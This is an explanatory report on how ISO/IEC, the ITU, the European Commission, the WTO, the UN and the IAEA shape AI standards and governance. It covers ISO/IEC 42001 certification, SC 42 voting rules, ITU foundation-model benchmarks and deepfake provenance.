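# International bodies in AI standards and governance: ISO, the ITU, the European Commission, the IAEA and the United Nations

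## What international bodies can do about AI

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) is national, but the companies that build the most capable models sell them almost everywhere. Several international organisations therefore work on rules that countries can share. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) write technical standards. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), enforces a law on AI companies. The United Nations (UN) gathers scientific evidence and brings governments together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no mandate over AI, but people who want an inspection body for AI usually take it as their model, because its inspectors check nuclear plants in countries that have agreed to let them in.

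None of these organisations does all of these jobs. ISO cannot impose fines. The European Commission can, but only within the European market. The IAEA has inspectors, but their mandate does not cover data centres.

### Four functions

A standard is a technical document in which a recognised body sets requirements, methods or definitions. Companies may ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding. In April 2026 Singapore proposed a standard for testing generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. As VietnamPlus reported in *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*, the draft covers benchmarking (scoring a system on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). More than 35 national bodies, which represent their countries in ISO or IEC, were due to discuss it that week. If they agree on a text, laboratories in Seoul and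 Berlin could test the same chatbot and compare their results.

The EU can make and enforce law. Its AI Act binds companies, and the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models that break it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against assuming that every provision already applies. Amendments in 2026 moved the main duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover.

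Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps an agreed rule, using evidence that other parties can trust. Under the IAEA's safeguards system, a government declares how much uranium a plant holds, and inspectors measure the material to check the declaration. No international body has a comparable right to enter AI data centres on its members' behalf.

The last function is coordinating governments and assessing evidence for them. In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for two days at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that will reconvene in New York in May 2027. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) says the event gave every country a voice in shaping AI, though ITU is itself a UN agency. The meeting did not create any new legal duties for participants.

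### Four kinds of body

An international body's powers depend on who created it and what powers they gave it. States created the ITU and the IAEA by ratifying founding treaties, and each organisation has only the powers in its treaty. The ITU has 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other groups also join its technical work but have no vote on its treaties. The ITU's authority varies by subject. Its Radio Regulations, which cover the use of radio frequencies, are a treaty that binds states. The ITU calls its standards, including those on AI, Recommendations, and they are not binding by themselves.

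ISO and IEC are private associations, although their Geneva headquarters and one-member-per-country structure make them look like intergovernmental bodies. Their members are national standards bodies, some of them government agencies (China's) and some private non-profits, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A government has as much say in ISO as it has in its own national body. ISO and IEC share one committee on AI, SC 42, which first met in April 2018. The officer list published by its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), shows an American chair and working group leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

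The European Commission differs from the other bodies because the EU's 27 member states have transferred part of their lawmaking power to common institutions. An EU regulation therefore applies in every member state without a further vote in national parliaments. The Commission also has leverage over foreign companies that want access to the European market. A Californian developer, for example, must comply with EU rules to offer a model to European customers.

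A forum such as the Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone. This is part of its appeal, because a government that would never accept inspectors or fines can attend without giving up much.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Lawyers call standards, certificates and statements of principle "soft law" because no authority enforces them directly. Soft law on AI has grown much faster than statute, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). The paper lists two documents among those that appear to be succeeding. One is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation manages its AI, and the other is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. A company may have strong reasons to follow such a document even though nobody can punish it for declining.

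Standards gain force most directly when laws cite them, and the wording of the law determines how much force they gain. In the EU, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take its product to meet the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) creates a looser link. It requires operators of critical infrastructure under AI control to adopt a reasonable risk policy that "considers" a federal framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework, so an operator can consider a document and then depart from it. The statute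 gives the ISO/IEC standard's number as "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint of 42001.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they followed a framework such as ISO/IEC 42001 and also found and fixed their own violations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect, and that the replacement has no such defence. The ISO standard therefore lost its legal value in Colorado, although its text had not changed.

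Dependence on standards can also delay the law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes slow work in the European standards committee, whose members come largely from industry, as a key reason the high-risk duties were postponed. If the standards process fails, the Commission can issue "common specifications" instead. Until it does, the people who draft the standards have some influence over when those duties take effect.

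Public buyers can make a document compulsory for their suppliers without a law that covers the whole market. *Position* (2026), which argues for ISO-like protocols in AI governance, cites the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Suppliers adopted it because public buyers demanded it, and the paper proposes spreading a standard document on AI risks in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because a supplier can look up its components but must use judgement to describe an AI system's risks, so two honest suppliers could fill in the same form very differently.

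Private contracts can also make a standard binding. A bank can require its software supplier to hold a certificate, and a supplier that loses it is then in breach, even if the law doesn't require one. *Position* cites the EU's data protection law as a precedent, because companies turned its broad duties into daily practice partly through ISO 27001, a standard on information security. Insurers can encourage compliance by charging more to customers that ignore a standard, or by refusing to cover them. American fire insurers had a similar aim in the 1890s when they backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers could also ask for AI certificates, though a certificate about a company's procedures probably predicts losses less well than a test of a cable's insulation.

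Standards also matter in negligence cases, where the judge or jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done. Colorado's new law dropped the duty to run a risk programme, but Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) still expects businesses to use AI standards to show reasonable care. Such evidence does not settle a case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court ruled against a tugboat owner whose tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most other tugs had none either, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

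Legislatures can decide in advance what legal effect following a standard will have. The Texas Legislature did this for cybersecurity in 2025. Its law protects businesses that meet its criteria from punitive damages after a data breach, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* (2025). The law's list of recognised frameworks includes the ISO/IEC 27000 series and the Center's own security controls.

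### The trade agreement behind international standards

A company that sells AI in several countries must follow several laws, such as the AI Act in Europe and, since January 2026, a framework act in South Korea. If every country also creates its own tests, the company must retest the same product for each market. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had a treaty to address this problem since 1995, though it was applied to AI only much later.

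The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) distinguishes mandatory technical regulations from voluntary standards. Under Article 2.4, a state that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards if they exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from them where they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Article 2.5 gives states an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation accords with them and serves one of the aims listed in the treaty, other states must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise.

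A government must notify other members of a draft rule that may significantly affect trade if no international standard exists or the rule differs from the existing one. It must do so while it can still amend the text, and it must take members' written comments into account. A parallel rule covers conformity assessment, the checking of products against requirements. Under a code of practice, standards bodies should also build on international standards and allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft.

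All this makes an international standard the default starting point for WTO members' product rules, which helps explain why governments and companies fight over the wording of non-binding documents. The treaty defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, rather than listing approved standards bodies. A purely European organisation does not meet this definition. The WTO does not write standards itself, as its deputy director-general Paugam acknowledged at a summit in Seoul in December 2025 (Mercojuris, *El DGA Paugam subraya el papel de la OMC*). At the same summit, ISO, IEC and the ITU issued a joint statement on the value of international standards for AI, which ISO presents as a commitment to closer cooperation (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025).

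Governments already use the procedures of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) for AI. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021 (Locks, 2023). Most of the committee's work is discussion between governments. At its 100th meeting, in November 2026, members discussed 79 trade concerns about all kinds of products (WTO, *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting*, 2026). *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025) examines how the treaty could make AI rules more transparent and less fragmented.

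The TBT Agreement nevertheless applies to only part of AI, because it covers products and excludes services. A model inside a medical scanner is part of a product, but the same model behind a website looks much more like a service. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (Benifei, 2026), a discussion paper by a member of the European Parliament, describes AI as affecting goods, services and data flows, but the agreement covers only the goods. Article 1.4 also excludes governments' own purchasing specifications. Only states can bring a dispute, so a company with a grievance must first persuade a government to take it up.

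### One requirement, from principle to audit

Engineers at a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might suspect that the software marks people down for gaps in employment, which would hurt parents who return to work. How does that suspicion end up in a record that an outsider can check?

The OECD's Recommendation on AI, which governments adopted in 2019 and amended in 2024, sets out the principle that those who build and use AI should manage its risks systematically throughout a system's life. It does not specify what they should write down, which is left to standards. The foreword to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) says that principles "must be embedded in the standards we develop".

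The ISO/IEC 23894 standard gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and keep a written record of the results. The company now opens a risk register. A typical entry would describe the problem with employment gaps, name the people it could harm, estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and assign one employee to reduce it by a set date.

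So far the company has managed risk voluntarily. From December 2027, the AI Act will require it to run and document a risk management system, because the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk. Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone will not provide it.

An audit tests whether the company acts on its register. An auditor might pick the entry on employment gaps, ask for the test results, and check that the responsible employee acted on them. Auditors need rules too. In 2022 SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and Singapore runs an accreditation programme for the standard. Under the AI Act, the provider of recruitment software generally carries out its own conformity assessment, and authorities can demand the file afterwards. Both approaches mainly check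 the company's process, so a well-kept register can still omit the worst risk if nobody at the company thought of it.

### The bodies compared

The table includes several organisations with a smaller role in AI than those above. Membership figures for ISO, IEC and the IAEA are approximate.

| Body | Founded | Members | Main function | Binding power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | 1947 | About 175 national bodies | Writing standards | None by itself |
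| IEC | 1906 | About 90 national bodies | Writing standards | None by itself |
| ITU | 1865 | 194 states, plus over 1,000 companies and other groups | Writing standards; coordinating radio spectrum | None; its AI standards are Recommendations |
| European Commission | 1958 | Institution of the 27-state EU | Proposing and enforcing law | Yes, over companies that serve the EU market |
| CEN and CENELEC (European standards bodies) | 1961 and 1973 | National bodies of 34 countries | Writing European standards | None directly; harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity |
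| IAEA | 1957 | About 180 states | Verifying nuclear commitments | None |
| UN | 1945 | 193 states | Coordinating governments; assessing evidence | None through its AI panel or the Global Dialogue |
| OECD | 1961 | 38 states | Coordinating policy; assessing evidence | None; its AI principles are a recommendation |
| Council of Europe (human rights organisation, separate from the EU) | 1949 | 46 states | Drafting treaties | Its AI convention binds only states that ratify it |
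| International network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Ten founding members, including the EU | Sharing methods for testing AI | None |
| WTO | 1995 | 166 states and customs territories | Making trade rules; settling disputes | Indirect: limits how members write technical rules for products |

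## ISO and IEC: how the international AI standards are written

SC 42, the AI committee that ISO and IEC share, belongs to JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. JTC 1 proposed it at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the governing boards of ISO and IEC completed its approval in May 2018. SC 42 writes the AI standards that apply across industries and advises committees on narrower subjects, such as medical equipment or lifts, when their work involves AI.

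### The committee and its members

ANSI provides the secretariat, which circulates drafts, organises meetings and runs the ballots. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired the committee since it began, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. Holding the secretariat probably gives the United States some say over agendas and timing, but it brings no extra vote, and the chair doesn't vote.

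National bodies join either as participating members, which must vote on drafts, or as observing members, which can read and comment. ISO's committee page from December 2020 listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. By September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) listed 49 and 26, about a third of them from developing countries.

SC 42 had published 6 documents by December 2020 and 40 by September 2025. A copy of ISO's project list from June 2026 shows 43 published and 49 in progress. These totals slightly overstate the committee's output, because more than a dozen of the published documents are technical reports, which survey a subject and set no requirements. One is a 169-page collection of examples of AI in use, according to *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a catalogue from the reseller iTeh Standards.

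More than 800 experts draft the standards in working groups. Five of these groups belong to SC 42 alone and cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. Another six, shared with other committees, cover testing, health, functional safety, language processing, conformity assessment and finance.

### From proposal to publication

A standard usually begins as a proposal from a national body, and the members then have 12 weeks to vote on whether to start work. In April 2026, for example, SC 42 opened a ballot on a framework for describing an AI system that someone is about to assess. ISO (2026) listed the closing date as 15 July, 12 weeks later. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the joint rulebook, requires committee votes to win a simple majority of the participating members voting, unless the rules set a higher threshold. In a committee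 as large as SC 42, the Directives have also required at least five participating members to name experts who will work on the proposed standard.

A working group then writes a working draft. National bodies appoint the group's experts, but the experts speak for themselves at this stage. Two documents had only just reached this stage in June 2026, one on red teaming and the other on the data that an AI incident report should contain.

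The text then goes to the national bodies as a committee draft, typically for 8 to 16 weeks of comments. Each national body forms its view through a mirror committee, a group of experts from its own country who follow the work. India's is LITD 30 at the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS). The drafters must answer every comment, which can take longer than writing the original text, since one country may want a clause made stricter while another wants it deleted.

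When the committee reaches consensus, it sends out a draft international standard for a 12-week "enquiry" vote. All national bodies in ISO and IEC may vote, including those outside SC 42. If the draft passes, a final draft normally goes to an eight-week vote, in which members can only accept or reject the text. Standards on logging AI systems' activity and on human oversight had both reached the final-draft stage by June 2026.

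The ballots and comment periods alone take about 40 weeks, and the whole process usually takes about three years. The table shows how long SC 42 spent on several documents. It combines ISO/IEC JTC 1's published meeting history with later publication dates and the June 2026 list. Each period starts when SC 42 agreed to ballot the proposal or, for ISO/IEC 42001, when it approved the project.

| Document | Subject | Start | Published | Time taken |
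|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explaining how AI systems reach their outputs | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 months |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Assessing the impact of AI systems | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verifying and validating AI systems | April 2022 | Awaiting final vote in June 2026 | At least 50 months |
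| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | April 2023 | Awaiting final vote in June 2026 | At least 38 months |

New rules may shorten this. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that a single edition of the Directives would apply from 5 October 2026. The new edition gives every project 36 months to reach approval, and projects that miss the deadline lapse automatically. Only international standards and their amendments can get an extension, which is limited to one of up to a year. The chair can shorten the first ballot to eight weeks or skip the committee draft. Under these rules, the document on explaining AI systems would have lapsed long before it was finished, because it is a technical specification and not eligible for an extension.

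A deadline can push a working group to settle an argument, but it may also lead the group to drop whatever its members disagree about most.

### How the votes are counted

Under the Directives, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour of a draft international standard, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. In its August 2026 bulletin, ISO (2026) shortens this rule to approval by at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote. The changes ISO announced for the October edition do not include new thresholds.

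Suppose 24 national bodies vote, all of them participating members, and 17 are for the draft and 7 against. The draft passes the two-thirds test, which requires at least 16 votes in favour. But it still fails, because at most a quarter of the votes, or six, may be against.

When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is the harder test. The two-thirds test matters when other national bodies vote too, because it stops them from pushing a draft through without enough support from the members who worked on it. If 15 participating members support a draft, 9 oppose it and 12 other bodies support it, negative votes are exactly a quarter of the total, which is allowed. But the draft fails because only 62.5% of the participating members support it.

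The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments. In the first example, if two of the seven opponents gave no technical reason, only 22 votes would count. Five of those, about 23%, would be negative, and the draft would pass. A national body that wants to stop a standard therefore has to explain what is wrong with it, and the drafters can try to win its support by fixing the problem.

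### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. The standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) have the same basic structure, so a company certified to either already has much of the system in place.

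The first three clauses give the scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which activities the system covers and whether the organisation develops, provides or uses the AI | The written scope |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility | The policy and the list of roles |
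| 6. Planning | Set criteria for AI risks, plan how to assess risks and impacts, choose controls | The risk criteria and the reasons for each control |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and reliable records | Training records for the people who test models |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and repeat them after significant changes | The assessment for the latest release |
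| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and have management review them | Internal audit reports and minutes |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | The record of one failure, from discovery to repair |

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system, from setting requirements to testing, release, monitoring and keeping event logs. Under others, an organisation records where its data came from, gives staff a way to report concerns, and plans how it will tell users about incidents. The annex also has controls for suppliers and customers, which matter to a company that builds its product on somebody else's model.

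A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists each control and gives the reason for including or excluding it. A company that only buys AI tools could exclude some of the controls on development. The statement is probably the most useful document for a customer, because it shows which controls the company has left out.

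Four other standards support this one:

- ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms. It treats an AI system, roughly, as an engineered system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risks from AI.
- ISO/IEC 42005 explains how and when to assess a system's effects on individuals and society, and how to document the result.
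- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

Risk assessment and impact assessment overlap, but they start from different people's interests. The company from the previous section, whose recruitment software may mark down applicants with gaps in employment, could include lawsuits and lost customers in its risk assessment. Its impact assessment would start with the applicants and cover who might lose a job offer, whether they would find out, and how they could challenge the decision. ISO/IEC 42001 requires both because an impact assessment can include harms that cost the company nothing.

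Auditors cannot certify a company against the risk or impact guidance, because neither document sets requirements. ISO's June 2026 list also includes 42003, a draft guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001. Smaller companies in particular may need this guide, because ISO/IEC 42001 specifies what to achieve but leaves much of the method open.

### What a certificate covers

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The audit normally has two stages. The auditors first read the documents and decide whether the company is ready, and then they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the written procedures. The company must correct any serious failure they find before it gets a certificate. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

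The client chooses and pays the certification body, so the auditors have a commercial reason to keep the client happy. Accreditation is meant to counter this. A national accreditation body checks the certifiers' competence and independence, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, gives it criteria specific to AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 argues that auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems with ethics, data quality and transparency. Auditors who certified companies before July 2025 did not have the published standard to follow.

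Several large AI companies hold certificates. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering specific services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025. Microsoft obtained a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, later that year.

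A certificate covers only what is in its scope. If the scope is the management system for one product, the company's other products are not covered. Likewise, a certificate for a cloud service does not mean an auditor has examined how another company trained the models it hosts. A careful buyer would therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability.

### A certified process can produce an unsafe model

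The most serious criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 is that certification covers how a company works but not how its models behave. The standard contains no test that a model must pass. Companies set their own risk criteria, and the auditor checks whether they apply them.

The standard doesn't set a minimum score for safety tests, so two developers with very different thresholds could both get a certificate. One might release a chatbot only if it refuses 99% of test requests for help with making weapons, while the other accepts 80%. Both could be certified if they keep good records, have the right managers sign off each release, and investigate failures, even though the second chatbot is far more dangerous. An auditor could question the 80% threshold if the company's own policy promised something stricter.

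Defenders can reply that a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. Developers replace their models every few months and change them in between. A management system continues from one model to the next and can catch failures that a single test would miss, such as a team changing a model without repeating the safety tests. This is a good reason to certify the process as well, but it doesn't make the certificate evidence that any given model is safe.

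SC 42 has started to fill the gap. The proposal on describing an AI system under assessment comes from its joint group on conformity assessment. A second proposal, which also went to a ballot in 2026, concerns checking an AI system's "functional correctness", meaning whether it gives the right results for its intended task. This is a fairly narrow property, because a chatbot could do its intended task very well and still help someone write malicious software. A third document, ISO/IEC 42007, will guide people who design certification schemes for AI systems. It had reached the enquiry stage by June.

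It is too early to tell whether certification under ISO/IEC 42001 changes what companies do. The first certificates date from 2024, so their holders have not yet completed a three-year cycle. Older management standards have a longer record. In a 2010 study, the business researchers David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, using a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

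The comparison with AI is loose, since ISO 9001 is about quality, not preventing injuries. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek certificates, and matching them with similar companies only partly corrects for this. Still, the result suggests that a management standard can accompany better business performance without much effect on harm. A similar study of AI would need comparable records of incidents at certified and uncertified companies. SC 42's draft on incident reports could eventually help provide these, if companies use it.

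### Who writes the texts and who can read them

Another complaint is that companies write the rules for themselves. ISO does not pay the experts, whose employers generally cover their time and travel. A large AI company can easily spare an engineer for three years of meetings, but a small charity usually cannot. ISO/IEC JTC 1's count of more than 800 experts does not show what share work for companies. JTC 1 does list the involvement of consumer and societal groups among the challenges that SC 42 faced in 2024.

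The voting rules provide some protection against company influence, because companies have no votes of their own. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, it would take 13 negative votes to block a draft, so a company that controlled one country's position could not block it alone. But a multinational company can place employees in several mirror committees, and much of its influence comes before the vote, when a few people in a working group write the text that everyone else will comment on.

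Outside organisations can also join as liaisons. ISO's June 2026 page lists 26 with broad access to SC 42's work, among them Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law takes part in a working group. Liaisons can comment on drafts and suggest changes but cannot vote. This gives a well-prepared organisation a chance to influence the standards, though it still needs staff to do the work.

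Price is a separate barrier. ISO/IEC 42001 costs about 200 Swiss francs for roughly 50 pages, and the supporting standards are sold separately. The price is trivial for a company seeking a certificate, which will spend far more on the audit, but it is a bigger problem for a journalist or job applicant who wants to know what the certificate means. It also makes public criticism harder, because critics have to buy the text or work from summaries.

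Standards bodies reply that sales help to pay for their work. This argument has some merit for national bodies, many of which depend on selling standards. It is weaker for the central offices in Geneva, which are funded mainly by national bodies' dues, according to the earlier edition of the ISO/IEC Directives. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, free.

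### Generative AI, agents and testing

SC 42 approved the ISO/IEC 42001 project two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the standard appeared a year after the release. Because the standard does not depend on any particular kind of AI, organisations could apply it to chatbots at once, but it also contains very little about how models behave.

Technical documents go out of date faster. ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, which describes how machine-learning systems work, both date from 2022 and need amendments to cover generative AI. In June 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the amendments had completed the enquiry vote but neither had been published. A separate guide to the risks of generative AI was at the committee stage, and work on the quality of generative AI output had just begun.

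No title on ISO's June 2026 list contains the words "general-purpose", "frontier" or "agent". An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching the web, running code and sending messages. Some of the drafts would still be useful for agents. A log of an agent's actions could help an investigator work out why it deleted a file, and the human oversight standard is relevant to deciding when a person should approve the next step. But neither the logging standard nor the human oversight standard was written specifically for a system that might take hundreds of actions before anyone checks them.

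The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing and includes the slow-moving document on verification and validation in the table above. SC 42 has published an overview, but in June 2026 it was only starting to draft the parts on red teaming and on the quality of systems that turn text prompts into text. At SC 42's usual pace, those parts would probably appear in 2028 or 2029. Companies and government institutes already red-team models with their own methods, so the standard may record those methods. That would still have some value, because a shared method lets a buyer compare two test reports.

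Several committees want to write about testing, and the overlap also takes up time. At its April 2024 meeting, SC 42 complained that the software engineering committee's proposed standard on testing machine learning overlapped heavily with a document already under development. BIS has posted the resolutions that record the objection.

SC 42's longer-term plans are cautious. In the road map that ISO/IEC JTC 1 circulated in September 2025, the data group planned work within 12 months on managing the information that agents use as context. The applications group hoped to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. The computing group's plans for five or more years ahead listed a "potential AGI related topic", on AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

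## The ITU: AI standards from a treaty organisation

In March 2025, the ITU approved a standard on benchmarking models that turn text prompts into text. SC 42 was only starting to draft its document on testing such systems 15 months later, in June 2026. The ITU can move quickly partly because a technical draft can become an ITU standard without a vote.

European states founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it is now the UN agency for digital technologies. Its company and university members can propose standards, help draft them and comment on other members' texts, but only the 194 member states can vote.

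### Sectors and conferences

The ITU has three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector (ITU-R) manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and its work on AI includes ways to automate radio spectrum monitoring. The Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T) writes most of the ITU's AI standards. The Development Sector (ITU-D) helps poorer countries build networks and train staff. In 2025, ITU-D and ITU-T ran workshops on AI and its standards for 253 people from 16 states in Asia and the Pacific, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026).

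Every four years the member states meet at a Plenipotentiary Conference, where each has one vote, to set the ITU's priorities and budget and elect its leaders. At the latest conference, in November 2026, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States won a second term as secretary-general with 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). A Council of 48 states governs the ITU between conferences. African states hold 13 of the seats and Western European states hold 8, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Africa therefore has far more weight in the ITU than in the AI industry.

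### How a study group approves a Recommendation

ITU-T drafts its standards in ten study groups. A member submits a written proposal, and if the group accepts it, editors develop the text over several meetings. The group then follows one of two procedures.

| | Fast procedure (alternative approval process) | Traditional procedure (traditional approval process) |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | Technical standards | Standards with policy or regulatory consequences, such as those on telephone numbering |
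| First step | The study group consents to the text | The study group decides that the text is ready for consultation |
| Consultation | Four-week "last call" for comments from states and other members | About three months; at least 70% of the states that reply must let the group consider approval |
| Approval | Automatic if nobody makes a substantive comment; otherwise a further review or a meeting | At a study group meeting |
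| Opposition that blocks approval at a meeting | Two states | One state |

Most technical standards go through the fast procedure, which counts silence as agreement, so a state that has never read a draft has the same effect on the outcome as one that supports it.

Many states do not attend the ITU's study group meetings. ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026) records 196 delegates from 42 countries, about a fifth of the ITU's member states, at a July meeting of the group that covers signalling and test specifications.

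If two of those 42 countries opposed a draft, the group could not approve it at the meeting under either procedure. In an ISO ballot, two negative votes out of 42 would be less than 5%, far below the level that blocks a standard. The ITU's rules thus give a small minority of governments much more power than ISO's rules give a small minority of national bodies.

The ITU combines expert consensus with voting by states. Experts do most of the drafting, but states can stop the result. Engineers in a drafting group try to check whether an objection is correct, and they may change the text even if only one person raises it. Governments can oppose a text because they dislike its political consequences, and each has an equal vote, however much it knows about the subject.

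### F.748.44, a standard for testing foundation models

Recommendation F.748.44 sets out how to benchmark foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. They are much like what EU law calls general-purpose AI models. ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024) records that China Telecom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed the work on 1 April 2024. The study group consented to the text on 24 January 2025, and ITU approved it on 16 March. The process took less than a year, whereas SC 42 typically takes about three years.

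The contents page of ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) lists requirements under six headings: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. A tester chooses which abilities to measure, assembles a dataset, runs the model on it and scores the answers. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes datasets with multiple-choice and subjective questions at different levels of difficulty. The standard covers both automated and manual evaluation because software can score a multiple-choice answer, but a person may have to judge an essay.

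It also sets requirements for datasets, but two laboratories might meet them with different questions. If one laboratory gives a chatbot 85% and the other gives a rival 80%, a buyer cannot tell which chatbot is better, because the first test may have been easier. Fixed questions would make the scores comparable, but developers could then train their models on the published answers.

None of the headings covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone write malicious software. "Reliability" could include some safety tests, but the standard seems to be mainly about performance. Its stated purpose also became narrower during drafting. In an early summary, the ITU said evaluation should help people understand the risks that foundation models may pose to society. The approved summary instead emphasises comparability and helping users choose products.

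It is unclear whether anyone uses F.748.44. Its appendix of use cases shows that the drafters had particular applications in mind, but the ITU's work programme entry lists no supporting members, and companies do not have to tell the ITU when they apply a Recommendation. Chinese testing institutes and buyers are probably the most likely users, because Chinese organisations have driven this series of standards.

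Four of them, including China Mobile and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, put forward the final draft of a companion standard, F.748.77, in September 2025. It covers general assessment criteria, including security. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* gives its approval date as 14 December 2025. Chinese organisations had proposed the project in June 2023, about 30 months earlier. The fast procedure shortens the final approval, but not the time members take to agree on a draft.

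### Detecting deepfakes and proving where media come from

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. ISO, IEC and the ITU work together on deepfakes through the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. Its first two papers, one technical and one on policy, appeared at the ITU's 2025 summit, according to ITU's *AI standards exchange database welcomes contributions*.

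The collaboration covers two approaches. The first is detection, in which software looks for signs that a recording is fake. Detectors make mistakes, and these matter most when fakes are rare. Suppose a news agency checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real videos will flag 90 fakes and 495 real ones, so only about 15% of the flagged videos are fake. A standard can require suppliers to measure and report both error rates in the same way, although it cannot make their detectors more accurate.

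The second approach is provenance, which records where a file came from. A camera calculates a short digital fingerprint of a photograph and signs it with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed record of each change. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the file has changed since the last signature. This works only if the camera, the editing software and the website all read the same format, so provenance needs standards more than detection does.

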